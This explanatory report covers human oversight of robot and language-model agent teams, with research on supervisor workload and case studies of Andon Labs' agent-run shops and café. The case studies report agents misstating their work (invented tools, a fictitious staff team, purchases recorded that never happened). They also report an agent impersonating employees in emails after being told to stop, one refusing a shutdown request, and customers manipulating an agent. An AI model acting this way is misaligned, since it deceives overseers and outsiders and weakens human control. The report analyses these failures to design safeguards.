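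The estimate of seven also leaves the nurse no spare time, so it works only if the robots need her at evenly spaced moments. If both times instead vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages, a standard queueing calculation shows that a robot waits an average of 3.2 minutes for an interaction that averages 2 minutes. On average, 1.3 of the seven robots are waiting at any moment. If the wireless network fails and all seven need her at once, the last one waits 12 minutes.

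Average workloads can understate the difficulty of supervising several robots at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses measurements from one robot practising four skills to estimate that ten such robots would take 8.5% to 31% of one operator's time. By the same arithmetic, an operator could serve between 32 and 117 robots. But the paper warns that its averages don't establish a maximum number of simultaneous alerts or a maximum waiting time, and the researchers didn't run ten robots together. They suggest staggering the robots' work and pausing only the one that needs help.

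Changing the order of the queue can also help. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) discusses serving requests in order of arrival, shortest first or by priority. If a 5-minute request arrives just before a 1-minute one, taking the short one first cuts the total waiting time from 5 minutes to 1. On a hospital ward, though, a robot with urgent medicine should go ahead of both. Fleet-DAgger, a method that *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reviews, directs the operator to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. It assumes the operator can switch between robots instantly.

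### Losing track of the situation

People can't switch between robots instantly because they first have to work out what the next one is doing. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone control, describes three levels of situation awareness: noticing what matters, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. A nurse returning to the delivery robot may see that it has stopped without knowing that it is waiting for the porter or that the tea is getting cold.

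Course slides from MIT list three kinds of delay: waiting for the interaction itself, in the person's queue of decisions, and because the person has lost track of the situation. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added these delays to a fan-out model and tested the model with simulated aircraft. The predicted number of aircraft per person fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when operators handled only exceptions, it fell by 36%. Such reductions would cut the ward's estimate from seven robots to between two and four.

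Trust also affects how many robots a person can handle. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate gets less accurate. If the nurse checks the 12-minute robot every 4 minutes, her fan-out is 4/2 + 1 = 3. If she leaves it for 20 minutes, it may stand idle for 8 minutes. In the paper's user study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle.

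Most of this research predates language-model teams, which change what the person supervises. In the swarm simulation by Chen and colleagues, one operator directed 40 robots by confirming tasks and plans instead of attending to each robot, but had to use the interface every few seconds. The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of a nurse's workload, and a ward should instead measure how often the whole team interrupts her and for how long.

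### What a supervisor added in HMCF

In *HMCF*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a robot team that asks for help only when its agents disagree. One GPT-4o agent assigns the work. Each robot has its own GPT-4o agent, which checks whether the robot can do its part and asks for a new assignment if it can't. If the agents still disagree during reassignment, they ask a person.

The researchers simulated a house, a shop, a restaurant, an office and a garden. Each had ten tasks for a team of at least three robots of different kinds, and the team attempted each task ten times. They also tested versions with parts removed.

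| Version | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92.4% | 15.0 |
| No supervisor during the work | 88.2% | 17.0 |
| No supervisor and no checks by the robots' agents | 76.6% | 24.2 |

The supervisor raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points, or 21 more successes in 500 runs. The paper's figure of 4.76% is the relative increase. Checks by the robots' own agents added 11.6 points, so a ward should probably set those up before asking a nurse to supervise.

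The test doesn't predict how much a nurse would help. The supervisor was a robotics expert who knew the simulator, could answer each request only with yes or no, and was always right. A nurse would sometimes be wrong but could also explain what the team had misunderstood.

In the real test, two wheeled robots and a robot dog searched a laboratory for apples. When the smaller wheeled robot met an obstacle it couldn't cross, the assigning agent sent the larger one and gave the smaller one another area. The dog searched the table and chairs. None of the robots could reach the apples, so the team asked the supervisor for help, and together the robots and supervisor found all the apples. This was a single demonstration and reported no success rate. In InteractGen's later tests in a real office, HMCF succeeded 51% of the time.

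### Thirteen people edit faulty plans

Approving or rejecting a plan that is mostly right doesn't fix its errors. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) studies how people edit plans for teams of software agents. The paper's system, AMBIPOM, shows a plan as a diagram in which each step belongs to an agent for code, mathematics, web search or common sense.

The 13 participants came from one American industrial research laboratory, and all used language models at least daily. Each worked on eight questions, such as how far apart two basketball players were born. They received a plan that could contain errors, and had to correct it and find the answer.

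Everyone used two versions of the system, in varying order, with four questions in each. The basic version let people comment on the whole plan in writing or edit individual steps by hand. The advanced version also let them comment on a selected part of the plan, and merge or split steps with the model's help.

People answered correctly 71.2% of the time with the basic version and 63.5% with the advanced one. Each version had 52 answers, so the gap is only four answers, which is weak evidence that the extra tools did harm. But the tools didn't bring the improvement the researchers had expected. They did make editing feel easier, with mental effort falling from 4.4 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale, though the average time stayed at just over eight minutes per question.

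Participants usually combined methods, making broad changes in writing and then fixing details by hand. They trusted hand edits to do what they intended but found them laborious. Written comments on the whole plan were easier, but one participant compared them to rolling dice, because the model might change something else.

He and colleagues also tested the kinds of feedback without people. They damaged correct plans and gave a model written instructions for repairing them. The table shows the share of repaired arithmetic plans that produced the right answer.

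| Change needed | Comment on whole plan | Comment on selected part | Selected part, with whole plan visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword a step | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Give a step to another agent | 86% | 80% | 72% |
| Add a step | 86% | 13% | 38% |
| Merge consecutive steps | 86% | 86% | 90% |
| Merge parallel steps | 76% | 2% | 40% |
| Average over all five kinds of change | 84% | 55% | 66% |

Commenting on a selected part of the plan worked about as well as commenting on the whole plan for rewording a step or merging consecutive steps. Revising the whole plan worked far better for adding a step or merging parallel ones, but for one kind of change it also altered about one in 37 of the other steps. Comments on a selected part did not change the other steps. After any correction, the ward's screen should therefore highlight every difference between the old and new plans, as one participant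 suggested.

### How a correction disappears

A successful correction can be lost the next time the team replans. Suppose the nurse writes in the team's chat, "Only unsweetened cartons for Mrs Hale", and the kitchen robot puts the green carton back. Later the kettle fails again, and the scheduling agent replans the kitchen steps. If the model's input contains only those steps, still written as "pour black tea", the new plan may use the green carton again.

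AMBIPOM could lose a correction this way. When someone selects part of a plan and asks for a revision, the model receives that part and its connections to the other steps, but not the full plan or the earlier chat. He et al. left these out deliberately because extra text could distract the model and cause formatting errors.

HMCF has two similar weaknesses. When it reassigns work, the assigning agent reads a summary of who is doing what instead of the full conversation, so a correction missing from the summary doesn't affect the new assignments. The supervisor can also message one robot privately, but only that robot's agent receives the order, so later assignments don't take it into account as they would an order in the group chat. Neither study measured how often corrections were lost.

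The remedy is to store the correction outside the conversation as a standing rule. For Mrs Hale, the record would contain the rule, her name, the nurse who gave the rule and when it ends. Ordinary software would add the rule to the model's input each time the model replans, and a fixed checker would reject any plan that broke it. If the carton's contents were unknown, the checker should reject the plan too.

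In the swarm system from Chen and colleagues, the formal rules likewise stay in force while the language model revises the steps they govern. In the 40-robot simulation, the system handled 37 events, such as a missing resource or a closer source of water, and still kept tasks in every required order. The system enforces the rule as written in the software, so the nurse must still confirm that the rule matches what she meant.

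Some corrections should expire. If "Hold the tea until the blood test" still applied after the test, Mrs Hale would go thirsty all day. Before relying on the system, staff could give a correction, make the agents replan several times and check that the correction lasts exactly as long as it should.

### Trust, workload and missed errors

All of these ways of steering depend on people noticing what is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 people who supervised or reviewed an agent that uses a web browser. The agent displays its plan, describes each action and keeps screenshots, and people can edit the plan or take over.

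In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. Among finished attempts, the person and agent together made errors in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe searches and 10 of 12 calculations of the saving from an aquarium pass. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, although the basket contained only two.

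The second study compared three summaries of finished work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The nurse might likewise approve a reasonable account of how the team made the tea without checking whether the tea contained sugar.

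For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. The study had 12 people, so these estimates are rough, but they are a good reason to test a new display by how many errors people catch rather than by how confident they feel.

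Checking can also decline with fatigue. In the AMBIPOM study, where sessions lasted 70 to 171 minutes, participants often checked intermediate results early on, then accepted plausible answers later as they hurried to finish. They rated their trust in language models' answers at 3.6 out of 7 beforehand and their trust in AMBIPOM's assisted edits at 5.5 afterwards, but these ratings answer different questions, so they don't prove that trust rose. The decline in checking is worrying because a nurse's shift is much longer than these sessions.

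In the swarm study, the average score for plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 without human verification. The system reduced the volunteers' workload, but their heart rate and skin response rose when a resource was missing and they had to find an alternative. A low average workload can therefore hide short periods of stress, which on a ward might coincide with a patient's emergency.

Supervisors can step in too often. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes earlier search-and-rescue trials in which experts sometimes helped by redirecting robots but at other times intervened needlessly or made things worse. Less involvement also has risks. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites research suggesting that more automation may make people complacent. The same review describes a system that used eye tracking and behaviour to judge whether an operator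 had lost track of two simulated robots. It was right 74% of the time, which might be accurate enough to prompt a second look but not to decide who is in charge.

### Twenty-four guidelines

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) gives designers 24 guidelines for organising such teams. They apply to the agents, the people who work with them, the team's designers and the organisation. The paper was presented at AAMAS, a conference on agent systems.

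| Stage | Guidelines, in brief |
|---|---|
| Setting up | Start from the organisation's needs; choose a suitable way to communicate; make agents modular; fit them into existing systems; have teammates explain their abilities and limits; adapt agents to the person; train staff |
| Working together | Customise agents for the task; break it down together; supply sources, uncertainty and ways to give feedback; use prompts to verify results; keep messages short and practical; match initiative to the team's style; share the lead on linked tasks; keep the work visible; correct agents that stray from the goal |
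| Finishing | Be open about the agents' part in the work; record lessons |
| Learning | Adjust to new knowledge and updates; learn from feedback; audit the team regularly |
| Managing feelings | Assess the effects of an agent's personality and body; respond to emotions when appropriate; support relationships within the team |

The researchers held a workshop with 15 specialists in human-AI teams, then reviewed 93 papers and extracted 481 recommendations. They combined these with the workshop's ideas to make 27 guidelines. Ten more experts used the guidelines to suggest how people could have prevented a problem with a coding, legal, travel or health assistant. They also rated groups of guidelines for relevance and clarity. The researchers excluded one expert's responses because their quality dropped partway through. After the feedback, the researchers merged three pairs of guidelines, which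 left 24.

Nobody tested any of the 24 guidelines in a working team as part of this research. The experts' ratings are evidence that the guidelines are understandable and prompt useful ideas, mainly for workplaces, but they don't establish that following the guidelines reduces a team's mistakes. Some of the underlying papers may support individual recommendations, but those papers studied people working with language models in general, and few studied teams with autonomous agents.

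The experts also warned that step-by-step explanations could make people rely too much on agents, so the researchers revised their advice to say that people should be given "information" for checking results instead of "explanations". The flowchart results from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues support that change. On a ward, the guideline about keeping work visible should therefore mean showing the carton's label beside Mrs Hale's restriction, rather than a longer account of how the agent chose the carton.

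### Approving everything or only the risky plans

There is a reasonable case for having a person approve every plan. Agents can be confidently wrong, and a team that decides when to ask will sometimes fail to ask when it should. Approval also comes before the robots move, when a mistake is still easy to fix. In the swarm study, plans were much worse without human checks.

The argument depends on the nurse checking the two-hundredth plan as carefully as the first. Suppose the team makes 200 plans in a shift. Ten are wrong, and four of those are dangerous because they involve medicine or a dietary restriction. Checking all 200 plans at 20 seconds each would take her over an hour. If she grew tired and caught only 30% of the errors, she would stop three wrong plans, including about one of the four dangerous ones.

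Now suppose the team asks her only about the 40 plans that involve medicine or a restriction. Checking them takes 13 minutes. If she catches 80% of their errors, she stops about three of the four dangerous plans, though the six less serious errors go ahead. The catch rates are invented, and nobody has measured them for nurses and robot teams, so a ward would have to measure its own. Staff could do this by occasionally adding a harmless test plan with a known error, which the software would never let the robots carry out.

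Reviewers find it harder to stay attentive when a planner makes fewer mistakes. When He and colleagues had three models write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans that software could still read, GPT-4o-mini produced 28, and GPT-5-mini produced five. Someone approving GPT-5-mini's plans would see 39 good ones for every bad one, and might reasonably stop expecting to find errors.

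Under selective approval, a plan wrongly classified as not needing approval goes ahead without the nurse seeing it. Fixed rules about medicine, diet and contact with patients should therefore determine which plans need approval, not the planner's confidence. The nurse should also review a small random sample of the other plans. If she finds a dangerous one, the rules need changing.

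## Agent teams that run shops, cafés and warehouses

Most tests of agent teams last minutes or hours. When a team works for months, its early instructions can drop out of the model's input, and the people around it learn what they can get away with. A three-month trial of InteractGen in an office measured how satisfied people were. A few small businesses run by agents provide a harder test, because their results can also be measured in money.

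Nearly all of these businesses involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that gives language-model agents real money and a business to run. The agents write messages, place orders and direct people rather than robots, much as the ward's scheduling agent directs the porter.

### A shopkeeper gets a boss

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. Working alone, Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that customers persuaded it to give them discount codes and that it gave away goods ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. *Project Vend* (2025), which Anthropic published that December, describes a second phase with three agents. Claudius continued to sell food and drink, while an agent named Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. A chief-executive agent, Seymour Cash, set targets and decided on Claudius's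 financial requests.

The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. After Seymour's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many.

A refund can cost a shop more than the discount it replaces. If a drink costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, the shop still earns 40 cents after a 20% discount. If the shop instead refunds the full price after the customer has finished the drink, it loses $2. Anthropic doesn't give the actual amounts, but suggests that the business may have started to make money despite its chief executive.

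Seymour ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Seymour also made simple mistakes. One of its messages gave a revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, but understated the remaining gap by about $64, a subtraction error that ordinary software would have avoided.

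Anthropic found fixed procedures more useful. In the first phase, Claudius would answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, Anthropic instructed it to check both with its research tools before answering. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Claudius could also see what the shop had paid for each item in the inventory system, and use payment links to collect the money before ordering.

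These procedures probably helped because they brought in facts that Claudius would otherwise have guessed. Seymour mostly added a second opinion from the same model. Clothius was a better addition, partly, according to Anthropic, because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's. This ranking is a judgement, because Anthropic also changed the model, instructions and tools during the same period, and its employees grew tired of pressing for discounts.

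### What the operator found

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines with over 500 users and more than $14,000 in total sales. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly. The report and Project Vend aren't independent evidence, because some of the report's examples come from a business with the same name.

In the most costly example, an agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. It also offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. After someone asked whether these prices were viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. Reminders about profit often had this effect, so the results partly depend on how often people gave them.

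One deployment had two agents for daily operations and a third as chief executive. Over several months, Andon Labs saw no case in which an operations agent overruled or sidestepped the chief executive. This obedience is reassuring, but a team can also obey a confused leader. When customers wanted refunds and Andon Labs' staff didn't reply for about half an hour, the chief-executive agent wrote of a "nuclear" payment crisis and filled its records with useless notes and tasks. An agent team on a hospital ward will often have to wait for a busy nurse. Ordinary software should decide how long the team waits and whom it contacts next, so that a delay doesn't lead an agent to react in the same way.

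Agents also described things that didn't exist. One using GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when an employee challenged the claim, it gave a name and a list of inputs for the tool. Another invented a pricing team of four people with full names.

### A shop with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. The company gave an agent named Luna a budget of $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It found painters online, instructed them by phone and paid them when they finished. SFist (2026) reports that Luna then failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

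Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, writes that each of Andon Labs' shops and cafés has a lead agent with assistants for procurement, customer messages and logistics. Luna was therefore a team of agents, but most reports treat it as a single agent, so they don't show whether the lead or an assistant made a particular mistake.

Luna advertised jobs and chose the staff, but Andon Labs employs them and guarantees their pay. Blooloop quotes the company promising that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, but also warning that such guarantees will not last as experiments like this continue.

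Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the voice of its agent Luna, says that Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input, and consults a "Board" when a tool breaks or the strategy is unclear. The post answers a reader who had asked for logs of which decisions came from people. Given the invented shopping tool and pricing team, those logs would be much better evidence than the agent's summary.

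### The worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

Luna had written an employee handbook that required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days and allowed dismissal for repeated lateness. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna routinely forgave the lateness, and the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory.

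Headlines in August announced that an AI had fired a person. The reports, taken together, describe a more mixed process:

| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Wrote the attendance rules | Luna |
| Gave informal warnings and arranged extra training | Luna |
| Told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was a good fit | Andon Labs staff |
| Recommended a formal warning | Luna |
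| Mentioned the earlier warnings and prompted Luna again | Andon Labs staff |
| Recommended dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and carried it out | Andon Labs staff |
| Proposed a replacement | Luna |

Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes the second prompt, and Stan (2026), in *The AI store manager fired its first human*, describes the review. Pirate Wires (2026) adds that Luna itself thought the dismissal should be a conversation, so a person had to do it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, instead reports that Luna informed the employee.

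The prompts weren't neutral, because asking whether an employee is "really the right fit" hints at an answer. Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models and found that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones hesitated. If the replays included the same hint, they partly measured how models respond to hints. A more informative test would ask a neutral question and vary the facts, for example by making the employee late for three shifts instead of 17.

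Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports Andon Labs' policy that people step in only when a decision by the agent, Luna, is illegal or unethical. Luna's tolerance of a late employee was neither, but Andon Labs staff stepped in twice. They may have had good reason, since the shop had stayed closed for hours at a time. But because they stepped in, we can't know what Luna would have done alone.

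Forgetting the handbook is the same fault as losing a nurse's correction when the team replans, and it has the same remedy. An ordinary program could count late arrivals and create a task for a formal warning after the third. At this employee's rate, it would have created the task after about four shifts. The program shouldn't issue the warning itself, because someone has to judge whether a late arrival was excused. Enforcing the rule early would also have been fairer to the employee, who could reasonably have thought after weeks of tolerance that nobody minded.

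Luna was slow to dismiss the unreliable worker. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says that a human manager would have acted much sooner. Luna then hastily recommended a replacement who, Barmann reports, was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. Petersson worries more about later models, which companies increasingly train to pursue goals firmly.

The staff disagree about working for Luna. Ynetnews quotes employees who found it "nauseating" and "disgusting". A part-time worker told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had", and described his manager as close to a non-entity. He wasn't troubled by his colleague's dismissal and worried more that the shop was losing money.

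### Eggs without a stove

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in mid-April 2026 under an agent named Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona turned the lease into a prioritised list of tasks, advertised for staff and hired two baristas. It also arranged the electricity, the internet and the food permits.

Its worst mistakes involved stock. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at five in the morning, and a barista had to come in for it on his day off. It ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put its stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

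In Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that the model can hold only a limited amount of text, and the agent forgets placing old orders when they drop out of it. A stock list that ordinary software updates after each order would fix much of this. Buying the eggs was a different kind of mistake, because an order history would not have shown that the kitchen had no stove. Mona needed a description of the kitchen, or needed to ask the baristas before buying anything new.

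Mona also emailed the alcohol licensing authority in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. Staff told it to stop, but it then did the same under another colleague's name. It may have lost the instruction or read it as covering only the first colleague. Either way, the email software could have prevented the second incident by locking the sender's name and signature.

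Lichtenberg reports that the café passed a labour inspection, although Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden. It would help if the software held every message until the next shift unless a person marked it as urgent.

A smaller trial had similar trouble with records. About 25 journalists at Fortune magazine sent requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, before a conference. Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It rushed to order everything the night before the event. Petersson said the agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

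Vendo also refused forged authorisation on a hotel's letterhead, as its owners would want. But it refused a journalist's request to shut itself down and hand control to a person. The second refusal may have been right, since a customer shouldn't be able to close a shop, but the people in charge need a stop control outside the model.

### The money

| Business | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven vending machines | Up to August 2025 | Over $14,000 in sales, no meaningful profit |
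| Anthropic's shops, phase two | Late 2025 | Weeks with a negative margin became rare |
| Andon Market | About five months of 2026 | Balance down from $100,000 to $61,200, no profit |
| Stockholm café | First few weeks | Over $5,700 in sales, under $5,000 left of more than $21,000 |

The café reported sales of about $4,660 for the first two weeks, or about $330 a day. That isn't enough evidence for PYMNTS's headline, which described the café's business as booming. In one unusual deal, a customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and in another, a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the total includes both deals, they made up over a quarter of it.

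The balances fell by more than the businesses lost in trading, because both paid set-up costs and spent some of the money on things they still own. Petersson blames Andon Market's losses on Luna's leniency and poor business sense. Neither explanation is backed by a comparison with a human manager, who might also have lost money selling candles and books on the same street.

Agents have done best at vending. By June 2026, Petersson doubted that people could do much better than the agent at Anthropic's office. He guesses that agents could replace the staff of a retailer like Walmart in two years and of a health care company in five, and he names regulation and physical unpredictability as the obstacles. The café supports his point about unpredictability, but the dates are only guesses from a founder whose company builds such agents.

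### People who never agreed to take part

The baristas knew that the agent Mona was their manager, but people outside the café had no choice about dealing with it. Mona applied to the police for permission to put tables outside and enclosed a sketch of a street it had never seen, so the police had to send the application back. After a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY". Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, considers it unethical to take up strangers' time in this way and argues that a person should approve outgoing actions that affect others.

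Andon Labs argues that someone should find these failures in a small café before agents run businesses without oversight. That is a good reason to run the experiment, but not to send the emails unchecked. The company has already used the safeguard Willison wants, which is human review before an email is sent. In 2025, one of its vending agents wrote to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its algorithms, and human reviewers stopped the email. Reviewers at the café would still have learned what the agent tried to send. To save time, they could start with emails to public authorities and new contacts.

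Emrah Karakaya of Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology asks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. He is concerned about the organisation around the agent, which has to notice mistakes before they hurt someone. In the café, the baristas did much of this checking. They knew that eggs explode, and they took sandwiches off the menu when the bread didn't arrive. A business with fewer or less experienced staff would have lost that protection.

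Barmann calls the San Francisco shop a stunt with no clear purpose beyond marketing. Andon Labs does benefit from the attention, so it has a reason to publish striking stories. But most of the stories it publishes are about failure, so this incentive may distort which events become famous more than it makes the agents look better than they are.

### Amazon's managers overrule the schedule

Warehouses have far more staff than a café, and their managers can resist an AI system's decisions. *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) summarises a July 2026 Business Insider report on an AI system that recommends staffing levels in Amazon's warehouses. Managers repeatedly overrode the recommendations, found loopholes that let them add hours, and asked their superiors to switch the controls off. They complained that the system didn't account for urgency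 and moved workers away from areas that needed them.

Fadilpasic describes the system only as AI-powered, so the case isn't evidence about language-model agents or teams of them. But any agent team that assigns work to people could face the same resistance.

Amazon concluded that the software couldn't deliver its benefits unless managers followed it, but the managers thought following it would hurt their areas. Their overrides make this dispute hard to settle. If the system recommends 20 workers and the manager brings in 23, finishing the work on time doesn't show whether 20 would have been enough. And if managers override only the recommendations they distrust, the ones they accept will make the system look better than it is.

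To test whether overrides improve results, a warehouse could ask managers to record a reason for each one, then follow the system on randomly selected low-risk shifts and compare the outcomes. Forcing everyone to comply would produce cleaner data, but it would prevent the people most likely to notice a bad recommendation from acting on it. A hospital ward has the same choice when a nurse keeps changing the scheduling agent's assignments. Her changes may reflect information the agent lacks, such as that a patient needs more time.

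### How sensible orders can swing a supply chain

Mona's orders affected one wholesaler at a time. If agents also ran the wholesaler and the factory behind it, sensible decisions at each stage could produce a bad result for the whole chain. Researchers call this the *bullwhip effect* because a small movement at one end of a whip grows as it travels to the other.

Suppose a café, a wholesaler and a factory each keep one week's stock of paper cups. Every week, each replaces what it sold and adjusts its stock to the latest level of demand:

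order = this week's demand + (this week's demand − last week's demand)

Customers have been using 100 boxes a week, and in week 1 this rises to 110 and stays there. For simplicity, we assume that orders and deliveries happen within the week.

| Week | Customers use | Café orders | Wholesaler orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 180 |
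| 2 | 110 | 110 | 100 | 60 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 120 |
| 4 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

When customers use 10% more cups, the factory increases production by 80%, then a week later cuts it to 60 boxes. Each agent has followed its own rule correctly. The wholesaler treats the café's one-off purchase of extra stock as lasting demand, and the factory does the same with the wholesaler's. The swings would be larger if each stage kept more weeks of stock.

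Much of this goes away if the café shares its sales. The wholesaler and factory then know that lasting demand is 110, so each adds only 10 boxes to its stock. In week 1, the orders are 120 for the café, 130 for the wholesaler and 140 for the factory, and all three settle at 110 in week 2. As with the robots that didn't pass on an allergy, the agents need to share the facts behind their decisions as well as the decisions themselves.

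Forgetting makes the swings worse. An agent should subtract what is already on its way:

order = target stock − stock on the shelf − stock already ordered

If the café wants 500 cups, has 300, and waits three days for deliveries, an agent that checks stock every day but doesn't count cups already on order will order 200 cups each on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. It will receive 600 when it needed 200 plus replacements for those customers used in the meantime. Mona once placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which would fit this pattern, though some of them may have been for different goods.

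Another risk is that shops using the same model may raise or cut their orders together. Suppose ten cafés buy from one wholesaler, and each café's weekly order has a standard deviation of about 10 boxes. If the orders vary independently, the variations partly cancel out, and the total has a standard deviation of about 32 boxes. If all ten cafés react to the same news in the same way, that figure rises to about 100, and the wholesaler would need much more spare stock to serve the same cafés.

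These are calculations, not test results. The Stockholm café can't confirm them, because people presumably run most of its suppliers and can question a strange order. A proper test would put agents in charge of every stage, repeat the same demand many times, and compare their costs with those incurred by people and by a simple ordering formula. It should also report the worst runs, because an average can hide a run in which the shelves went empty.

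### What a few businesses can show

Running real businesses exposes agents to problems that benchmark designers would probably not think of, such as onion contracts, exploding eggs and a police form that needs a drawing of the street. A single case shows that a failure can happen, so these businesses are a good source of situations to test elsewhere. But one case, such as the single dismissal at one shop, is not enough to estimate how often a failure happens.

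There is less evidence about the dismissal than the amount of coverage suggests. Most of the articles rely on a single blog post by Andon Labs or on interviews with its staff. Pirate Wires' visit to the shop is one of the few independent checks, and it consisted mainly of a conversation with one employee.

The customers aren't typical either. Anthropic's employees tried for months to trick Claudius, which probably made its results worse than they would have been in an ordinary office. Some of Mona's customers come because an AI runs the café, which should increase its sales. Nobody has measured either effect.

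Petersson suggests that companies let an agent run a "shadow copy" of the business and see where it fails. This would provide the missing comparison for prices and orders, at no risk to customers. It would show little about how agents manage people, because no staff would receive the agent's instructions and be able to resent, ignore or correct them. To test that, a company with twenty similar shops could choose ten at random for agents to manage and publish the results of all twenty. It would also have to log every hint its staff gave the agents, because in San Francisco a few words from a person helped turn a warning into a dismissal.
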